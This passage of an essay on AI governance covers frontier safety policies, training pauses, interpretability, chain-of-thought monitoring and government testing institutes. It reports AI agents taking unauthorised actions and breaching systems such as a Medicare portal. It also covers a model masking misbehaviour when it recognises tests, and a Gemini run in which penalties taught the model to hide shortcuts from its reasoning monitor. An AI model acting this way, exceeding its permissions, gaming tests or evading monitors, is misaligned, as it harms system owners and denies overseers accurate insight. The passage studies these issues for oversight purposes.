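Technical change had a less direct effect, by making progress so fast. The biology trials would have been more useful if models had stayed the same for a few years, and a company with five years to reach SL4 might not have needed to drop it as a requirement.

Changes in the lists of risks are harder to explain. Version 3.0 of the RSP split chemical and biological weapons into novel and existing types and dropped radiological and nuclear weapons. It also dropped references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had only been assessing, and gave no reason. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four risks in December 2023, but in April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion and left it to its ordinary usage rules. OpenAI also replaced a general category for autonomy with one for AI that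 improves itself. Google DeepMind instead added a similar risk, harmful manipulation, in September 2025 to its Frontier Safety Framework, which in May 2024 had covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were building similar models at the time, so technical change can't explain why one dropped a risk five months before the other added it. They seem to have disagreed about which harms belong in a policy on catastrophes.

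### Five versions in five months

Anthropic revised the RSP more often after loosening it. The changelog in Version 3.4 records the following changes.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Broader arguments replace fixed tests; regular testing every six months instead of three; new threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; no more duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
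| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Full rewrite |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research; statement that Anthropic may still pause when it sees fit |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of help with novel chemical and biological weapons |
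| 3.4 | July 2026 | Threshold for automated research revised again; at least 200 employees, and no longer all cleared staff, see the full Risk Reports |

The threshold for automated research shows why Anthropic needed so many revisions. Version 3.0 set it at AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. This could mean either that AI abilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive, which is a much easier test to meet. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1. In version 3.4, it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other sources of progress ran out, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration.

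A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. It also crosses if overall progress is at least twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to research, AI is plausibly a main cause, and further acceleration looks likely. Doubling the pace is a demanding standard, because if developers used to gain a factor of nine each year from larger computers and better methods combined, they would now have to gain a factor of 81.

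These revisions make the threshold more precise, but each also gives Anthropic another chance to raise it so that it isn't met. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR reviewed internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. That is close to the threshold but doesn't clearly meet it. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and it compares Anthropic's pace with its pace a year earlier instead of with its pace when AI contributed little.

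Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026, five weeks after Version 3.4. It raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI in important settings from "very low" to "low". It kept the rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, since the models had reached the top of its best tests. The Next Web reports that senior people at Anthropic had disagreed about whether to raise the risk level. The company also published its own model Claude's criticism that one section of the report was more reassuring than the evidence supported. These disclosures somewhat support Karnofsky's view that a company will report bad news more readily if it does not have to stop. But moving from "very low" to "low" is a small admission, and no one knows what Anthropic would have written under the old rules.

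### Pausing without a promise

In June 2026 Anthropic still argued that a pause by one company would mainly change who was in the lead. It held that a credible slowdown needed several leading companies, in more than one country, to stop together and check on one another (Quartz, 2026). However, after two incidents reported in late July, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, Anthropic unilaterally halted the training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026).

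Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Each team had to meet predefined security criteria before returning to its normal work. This was also an if-then commitment, but Anthropic wrote it after the danger had appeared, when it knew what needed fixing. OpenAI had announced its own pause in August. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed that pause in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), arguing that companies should take the time they need to meet a safety standard instead of setting a fixed delay.

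In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. He announced further measures on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Press reports partly confused two of these measures, one of which is a delay in pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve weight security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

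The other measure is a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also lists it separately from the training delay. The pause does not withdraw models already on sale, and it does not in itself prevent Anthropic from using a new model internally or offering it to selected partners. The main danger of automated research arises inside the company, so a pause on release does little about it. A third measure addresses that danger. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable.

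Amodei presented these steps as voluntary and said he hoped to formalise them over time. He still opposes a general halt, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Supporters of Version 3.0 can say that Anthropic slowed down without a binding promise, before any test had clearly shown its next model to be dangerous. Under the old RSP, it might have spent those months arguing about whether a threshold applied. But Anthropic chose the measures, how long they would last and the conditions for ending them. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway.

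The harm to Anthropic is also unclear. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to work on safety and security. Its shares nevertheless closed 15.9% higher that day, so investors do not seem to have expected much harm to the business. Rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption may have helped the price, however.

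Eli Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* what the measures would achieve if AI is about to speed up its own development. He estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later if Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout, and about two months later with the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. These figures come from an uncertain model built by people who favour a much longer slowdown, but they suggest that the wait, the least noticed of the three measures, could matter more than the widely reported six-week delay.

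Amodei also wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This would turn the if-then commitment of 2023 into a rule for every company and weaken the competitive reason for abandoning it, at least among companies under the same law. But it would not make the tests clearer, and a company facing a legal ban would have even more reason to report that its model was below the threshold. Lifland supports giving governments this power but expects disputed judgements whatever the procedure. His group would prefer to cap the compute that companies can use for AI research. Compute is easier to measure than danger, but a cap would again tie the rules to a quantity that may stop corresponding to danger.

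## Oversight methods tied to how current models work

Most of the tests behind company policies measure what a model can do, leaving evaluators to guess why it acts as it does. Researchers can look for the reasons by studying the numbers inside the model, which is called interpretability, or by reading the text the model writes while it works on a problem. Interpretability assumes that people can translate the numbers into concepts, and reading the text assumes that the model does its important thinking in words. A new way of building models could make either assumption false.

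### Splitting activity into features

A language model passes text through many layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. The most ambitious form of interpretability aims to explain completely how these numbers produce the model's behaviour. In a 2021 passage quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), Elhage and colleagues compared this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped such an explanation might even help people anticipate safety problems in powerful models not yet built.

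Researchers soon found that single neurons were hard to interpret. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping combinations of neurons. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) treated superposition as the problem researchers had to solve before they could pursue their larger hopes.

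The main tool for this was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the list of activations, each d is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in the text. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding x accurately while keeping nearly every f at zero. Researchers then try to name a feature by looking at the passages that activate it. They usually have to train a new autoencoder for each model they study, so they repeat part of the refitting work, as reactor developers who needed exemptions did.

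### Google DeepMind's test

Scaling up sparse autoencoders was once one of two main goals for Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In March 2025 the team lowered their priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had reasoned that if autoencoders were going to help with ambitious tasks, they should already do something useful that simpler methods could not. To test this, the researchers chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including disguised ones.

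The team trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with disguises absent from the training data. Some of the test examples looked harmful but weren't, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in an alarming passage. One detector was a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The others used only one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder. The team expected these to work better on unfamiliar data, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

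The opposite happened. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing earns 0.5. A detector with one feature could not fit the training examples. One with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar data. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes on activations that the autoencoders had rebuilt scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar data than probes on the original activations, so the autoencoders were losing relevant information.

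The autoencoders did help Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) clean their data in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. One feature separated harmful from harmless requests very well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. Fixing such flaws also helped the linear probe, so comparing the two slightly understates the value of the autoencoders. But the team could also find such flaws with simpler methods.

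Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected to the inference, arguing that even a perfect autoencoder might lose this contest because the experiment mainly tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts. Smith and colleagues partly agreed and became less sure that the best possible autoencoder should win. They also said that this result alone would not have changed their priorities. Other teams had reported failures on other tasks, and the few successes seemed narrow or contrived. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later reported another failure. On an artificial problem whose true features were known, the autoencoders recovered 9% of them.

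By December 2025 the team had also given up the larger aim. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on problems where researchers can measure whether they are helping. According to Wiblin, Neel Nanda, a team member and a founder of the field, thinks the most ambitious vision is probably dead.

After the change, much of the team's 2024 work on autoencoders was of little use. The team had judged progress by how accurately autoencoders rebuilt activations with a given number of features, and later decided that it had learned little from this measure about whether they were useful. Its skill at working with a model's internals was still useful. The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misbehaviour on existing alignment tests, partly because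 it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations associated with that recognition and subtracted it, and the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better.

A paradigm shift explains only part of this. Linear probes beat autoencoders on the same model, so autoencoders would have disappointed researchers even if AI had not changed. But Google DeepMind also found that most existing techniques struggle with agents that use tools and reason at length, and researchers had developed many of those techniques on models that did neither.

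### Anthropic's shorter horizon

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change more gradually. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), Lindsey (2026) writes that over the previous year the team moved away from fully decomposing models and towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now tries to detect misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and find its cause, while continuing some basic research on how models think.

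One reason Lindsey gives for interpretability is demand from investigators, who wanted to know what Claude had been "thinking" in incidents where it attacked real systems. Another is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing out its steps than earlier Claude models could, so people may learn less from what it writes. Interpretability therefore becomes more valuable if reading the model's written reasoning, the other method in this section, stops working. This makes it a sensible hedge even for a company that currently learns more from the text.

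One of the team's newer tools, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version in *Circuits Updates* and released the code. The lens does not require a complete list of features, so it can be useful long before anyone understands the whole model. Other tools translate internal activity into sentences, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them. Lindsey does not consider these reliable enough to be a main line of defence. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of the field's new direction, warns that such tools can describe thoughts the model did not have.

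The losses from Anthropic's change are harder to identify. Researchers can still use methods and partial findings from the older programme, but a partial account of a model cannot support the strongest claim that a complete one might have allowed, that the model contains no hidden dangerous mechanism. How much was lost depends on whether anyone could have produced a complete account. Marks had long doubted that complete accounts would be worth much more than approximate ones, so on his view little was lost.

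### The case for a full account

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argues for continuing interpretability research in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He expects advanced AI to look very different from current models. Someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to see which changes would break it than someone who only knows that it passes today's tests. On this argument, uncertainty about future paradigms is a reason to do deeper research now, because general understanding should need less rework than a collection of tricks.

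Gao also thinks the work is progressing. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with more than two dozen attention heads, components that each have 64 channels. His team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it trained new models designed to be easier to understand, and he only guesses that the technique will extend to existing ones. Every current technique still scores zero by the strictest measures he knows.

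One reader replied that ruling out hidden structure would require holding all the detail of a large model in mind, which nobody could do. They still wanted the research to continue as part of a wider portfolio, because much of it seemed more likely to apply to future systems. Another reader thought the research might need ten years, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour. That would be too late if dangerous AI arrives within five years. It also raises Toby Ord's question again of whether to leave slow work to later researchers who will have better tools.

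New evidence complicates the decision to cut back. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. He blames the old image model's design flaws and weak tools for making its neurons look muddled. He found that 99 to 100% of neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret after ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data. Developers had made those improvements for other reasons, so in this case ordinary technical progress also made the networks easier to understand.

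If Cammarata is right, researchers put a lot of effort into autoencoders because they had misdiagnosed a problem, and a full account is closer than Google DeepMind thought. He calls his view a working hypothesis, and he works at Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability. testingthewaters adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results apply to models whose designs are secret. If the field had disbanded its ambitious teams in 2025, his view would have been harder to check. Researchers at OpenAI and Goodfire continued the ambitious work, so the field could still pursue it even though two of its largest teams were doing less of it.

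### Why safety plans came to rely on written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Developers adopted the practice to improve performance, and safety researchers noticed that they could read the steps. A model that plans to pass a programming test by altering the test may write that plan down first. People can read such a plan without any special theory of neural networks, and companies can use a second AI model to check far more text than people could. The method also took almost no extra work, since the models were already producing the text.

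The text has been useful in this way without developers having to keep it honest, so its usefulness may not last. Developers reward a model mainly for its answers, so the text has to help produce those answers, whether or not it informs a reader. As models improve, they can do more of the work without writing it out. Developers could also adopt designs that carry intermediate results forward as numbers instead of words, if these proved faster. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than they expected.

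### Google's accidental penalty

Training can directly damage oversight that relies on reading a model's written reasoning. If a developer penalises a model for writing about a shortcut, the model may stop taking the shortcut, or it may only stop writing about it. Google demonstrated this unintentionally when a penalty for shortcuts also applied to a model's written reasoning, in a small run that was not part of any released model. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the run, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

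During training, the model used terms related to shortcuts 61% less often, so anyone judging the run by its text would have seen a large improvement. But solutions with the characteristics of a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those characteristics track real shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

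This was one small run, and different training might produce a larger or smaller effect. But in a similar run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Even with the penalty, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) use the accident to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

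A developer that refrains from penalising a model for describing bad behaviour in its reasoning gives up an obvious way to discourage that behaviour, but keeps a method of oversight available for later models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that penalties would bring a benefit of 1 now but destroy a method worth 5 later. If the method has a 40% chance of surviving without penalties, keeping it is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2, and the developer should refrain. If the chance is below 20%, the developer should use the penalties. A developer convinced that readable reasoning will disappear therefore has less reason to protect it, and may help make the forecast come true. Shortcuts became more common under the penalty in Google's run, however, so the supposed benefit of 1 may not exist, which weakens the temptation to use penalties.

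A developer also has to know whether it still has the option. Cheng points out that one relevant benchmark did not exist when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, so nobody knew how unusual the model's score would be.

### Using a method that may not last

Reading what models write can still be worthwhile, even if the method soon stops working. Suppose a monitor costs 1 to install and prevents harm worth 3 a year. If it works for only one year, the company still gains 2. Now suppose that the company, reassured by the monitor, dismantles an older safeguard that also prevents harm worth 3 a year and would take two years to rebuild. When the monitor fails, the company loses 6 while it rebuilds the safeguard, three times what it gained. The loss comes from relying on a monitor that might soon stop working to justify removing a safeguard that is slow to replace.

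The same reasoning applies to documents. A company that cites readable reasoning in a risk report can drop the claim in the next report a few months later. A statute that names written reasoning as the required evidence of safety would keep requiring it after it had stopped being informative, much as compute thresholds stayed in force after developers turned to reasoning models. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability in more durable terms, as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A rule in those terms would let a developer rely on written reasoning this year and on internal monitors later, although somebody would still have to judge whether the new evidence was good enough.

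Lawmakers could instead try to preserve the property by requiring the most capable models to reason in text. That might help a good deal if the alternative were models that nobody could oversee. But it would favour one design, as American rules favoured light-water reactors, and could keep out a better design even after researchers had found another way to check it.

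## Government testing institutes and building capacity before rules

A rule that lets developers choose their own evidence of safety works only if officials can judge that evidence. In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute to employ officials who could do this. Neither institute could order a company to do anything. Both governments were building the capacity to regulate before they had settled what their AI laws should be.

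### Two institutes with the same name

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that the government should test models itself because companies' safety research followed no common standard and some tests required secret knowledge that only governments have. The institute started with a wide set of threat models, covering help with weapons and cyberattacks, harm to society, weak safeguards and loss of human control. It was part of a government department, had no statute of its own and was not a regulator.

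The US institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that mostly writes voluntary standards. The institute focused on national security and public safety, and it needed companies' consent to examine their models. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test major models before and after release.

The American institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By mid-2026 the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, had more than 100 technical staff, and its research leaders had run teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

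| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | A government department | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Legal power to examine models | None | None |
| Names since 2023 | AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (autumn 2026) |
| Emphasis since 2025 | National security and crime | National security, use of American AI, competition with China |
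| Late 2026 | Extra £120 million announced | No permanent head; publication of test results stopped |

### What survived the changes of 2025 and 2026

The British government renamed its institute in February 2025. In the statement *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), the minister responsible stressed national security and protecting citizens from crime. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his complaint about censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes a greater focus on the potential of commercial AI. CAISI would still test for vulnerabilities,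 however, and FedScoop wrote that its main role looked "more or less the same".

Lutnick gave openly political reasons for the change, and the British government cited its priorities. Neither government cited a discovery about AI. Tests for cyberattacks and weapons survived in both countries, probably because politicians of any party can treat them as national security. Testing for loss of control fared worse in the United States. The American body's official mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That wording gives its staff less reason to prepare for dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated.

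Most of the practical assets also lasted. Inspect, the model-testing software that the British institute released in 2024, is free for anyone to use, so a new minister could not have taken it away. The institute's testers also coped with a large change in the technology. They began with models that mostly answered questions, and by May 2026 they were measuring how long a hacking task AI agents could complete. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, reports their finding that this length had doubled every five months since late 2024, with the newest models well ahead of that trend. In the United States, the voluntary agreements with companies survived after President Trump revoked the order that much of President Biden's AI policy rested on.

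Under Biden, another part of the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced systems to report their safety test results and how they protected their models' weights. The proposal lapsed after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

The American body, CAISI, has had a much harder time since the spring of 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run it, then replaced him with Chris Fall before Burns had finished joining, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall resigned after three months. In June Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. According to reports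 that month, officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its results. Republican Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asked the White House to let it publish where possible.

In September Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department, and the centre became CAISSI. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In August the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing leading models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

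Some of the government's testing capacity may have moved to the NSA, which has more cybersecurity expertise than CAISSI. But researchers outside government cannot check or reuse secret results. The administration has also asked Congress to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million while cutting NIST's total, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A statute would make the centre harder to close or rename, but would not by itself stop an administration from keeping the centre's findings secret.

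### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, the lawyers who had described governance misspecification, turned the case for building capacity into a general strategy in *Radical Optionality* (April 2026). They recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the ability to regulate well. They assume that AI might, within ten years, change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and that nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it. They also assume that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that the capacity to provide it takes years to build.

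The fourth assumption is the main difference between Winter and Bullock's position and simply waiting. They think that recruiting scarce specialists, arranging secure testing and drafting powers that are both flexible and lawful will take far longer than a month. If a government could hire experts and set up secure channels that quickly, it could safely wait until the danger was obvious. The EU's experience supports their view, since its AI Office took about 19 months after applications closed to announce a lead scientific adviser.

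The first measure Winter and Bullock propose is better information. Companies would publish what they can without revealing secrets and report more sensitive facts privately to a government office. They estimate that the lapsed American rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. No company that commented on the proposal objected to the basic idea. Auditors would later check whether each company's safety policy was adequate and whether the company followed it.

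Employees can supply information that their employers leave out. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if assessing or managing such risks is part of their job. Winter and Bullock support a federal bill that would protect any AI worker who reports a substantial and specific danger to the government, even if nobody has broken a law. Their example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Releasing a similar model without warning would probably have been legal but could have caused serious harm.

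They would also let agencies update the definitions of which models a law covers. A few months after California's legislators passed SB 1047, with its fixed threshold of $100 million in training costs, DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the figure far faster than the legislature. But delegation gives unelected officials more power, and recent Supreme Court decisions limit how much Congress can delegate.

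The remaining measures are mostly about staffing and security. Governments would raise pay, hire faster and employ more experts than they currently need, perhaps including a reserve of private-sector specialists for emergencies. They would test models themselves and support independent testers. They would also write security standards for AI companies, since a government can't control how people use a model that a foreign state has stolen.

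A government could reuse nearly all of this investment under another paradigm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that AI becomes dangerous enough to need a strong regulator, and that it then does 3 units of harm a year until the regulator is working. Setting up the regulator takes three years from nothing, but only one year if the government already has trained staff, access to models and a flow of reports. Preparing therefore prevents two years of harm, an expected benefit of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 units, whichever paradigm causes the danger. If half of the preparation proves useless under the new paradigm and the rest saves only one year, the expected benefit is still 0.6 units.

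Building capacity early matters because a government cannot go back and prevent the harm done during the two years it would otherwise lose. The rule for committing favors capacity because it is easy to refit and reduces the loss from a closing window. The case weakens if the preparation is too narrow, as when a large staff is trained to run one test on one kind of model.

Winter and Bullock go further, arguing that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money" on such measures and devote effort and political capital to them too. They argue that even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost. Almost any project would pass that test, as with the climate models that assumed a catastrophe. The test also treats money as the main constraint. Skilled testers and politicians' attention are scarcer, and governments that use them on a poor measure have less left for a good one.

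### Four objections to building capacity first

| View | Main argument | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it to the market | Laws are hard to repeal, so legislators should wait until harm is clear | Small testing bodies are easy to shrink, and an unprepared government may regulate badly later |
| Restrict AI now | Some harms are permanent, so limits must come first | Early limits may fit the wrong kind of AI and push research abroad |
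| New powers invite abuse | Officials will use them too soon or against opponents | Start with powers to gather information, under elected oversight |
| Nobody will act in time | Governments will keep waiting for better evidence | Write triggers and review dates in advance |

Libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer favour "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. There is a good argument for this position in option theory. A law is partly irreversible once companies have organised themselves around it, and in Pindyck's pollution model, waiting is valuable because the harm may prove small. Winter and Bullock give a historical example. Congress regulated home taping in 1992, and the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost immediately, whereas Congress's restraint in regulating the early internet still looks like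 a good decision.

Winter and Bullock accept much of this. The dispute is mainly over what a government should do while it waits, since a government without testers or reports may learn very little. They also use the theory to argue against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US Senate removed from a bill in 2025 by 99 votes to 1. The ban would itself have been hard to reverse. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so nobody could have counted on it to lift the ban or to pass federal rules in place of the state laws.

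People who want binding limits now can point out that building capacity alone doesn't prevent the last year of harm in the example. Rules already in force would, which is worth another 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. If the harm were 30 a year instead of 3, those rules would be worth 6, enough to justify a considerable loss of innovation. Winter and Bullock answer that advanced AI could also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic, and that authoritarian states would continue the research anyway. They add that the strictest proposals, such as a treaty banning the development of the most advanced AI, had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. That may still be true of a ban, but by November Anthropic's chief executive was asking for a law that could block dangerous training, so politicians have a wider choice of limits than they had in April.

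The fear of misuse is that a government might use a new power too early. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) compares granting such a power to handing officials a hammer and hoping they do not imagine nails, and he admits that he can't rule out misuse. In the example, a 10% chance of a premature rule that causes a loss of 4 lowers the value of preparing from 1.2 to 0.8. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave new emergency powers off their list. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government abused powers intended for foreign adversaries and wartime.

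CAISI's recent history suggests another kind of misuse, in which officials suppress a testing body's findings. Some of the centre's critics worry that the government could alter or mute its results to suit the industry. Winter and Bullock recommend oversight by Congress and the White House, but White House oversight offers little protection if the White House itself is restricting the results. One reader of Bullock's article said the Supreme Court had ruled in June that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and thought it would be very difficult to build an expert staff under such conditions.

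Another reader thought the harder problem was deciding when to use the option, and Winter and Bullock have no complete answer. They want governments to regulate when the need becomes clear, but Anthropic's biology tests were still ambiguous even after the company had applied its safeguards. In the example, preparing is worth 0.6 if a prepared government has only a 50% chance of acting in time. Including the risk of premature rules lowers that to 0.2, so a programme costing more than 0.2 would not be worthwhile. Winter and Bullock suggest putting if-then commitments into law. Legislators could agree on these while the need was still hypothetical, but there would still be disputes over whether a model had crossed a threshold.

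### What governments learned in 2026, and when

The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence on the downsides of waiting. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and nobody told the government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). EU law already required serious incidents to be reported, but the EU could not yet enforce that requirement in July. Benifei complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in that month from a company blog post.

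Britain's institute was better funded, but Britain had no such duty. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the government on 4 September what reporting requirements covered incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Three days later Narayan told Parliament about a series of cases in which agents had gone beyond what their operators intended, including one that the AI Security Institute itself had reported. In October the government promised to examine how organisations could report serious incidents and near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

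In November a second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) what British law still lacked: mandatory incident reporting, a statutory power to examine models, a power to stop dangerous activity and protection for whistleblowers. Testers can find out what a model can do, but they will not learn what it has done inside a company unless somebody tells them. Britain had built only part of the capacity that Winter and Bullock recommend, and had left out reporting, one of the cheapest parts.

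The institute did give the government a source of advice that it trusted. On 29 November its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and proposed four principles, including rapid reporting of incidents and independent checks on developers. The transcript is in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). HM Treasury had already announced an extra £120 million for the institute in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

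The known direct harm in Australia was small, as supporters of waiting can fairly point out. But an incident that does little damage is the least harmful warning a government can get, and it becomes less useful as the technology changes. If the length of the hacking tasks that agents can complete doubles every five months, it grows by about 50% in three months. Officials who hear in September about an agent that misbehaved in June would then be studying an agent noticeably weaker than those in use by September.

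### Deadlines and audits

Two American states have set deadlines for such reports. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's limit drops to 24 hours if the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The 12-day difference between the main deadlines hardly matters for learning about AI in general, because at the British institute's rate of growth, the tasks agents can complete become about 7% longer in 15 days and 1% longer in three. It can matter a great deal to the owner of a breached system, who may need to close a gap or warn the people affected.

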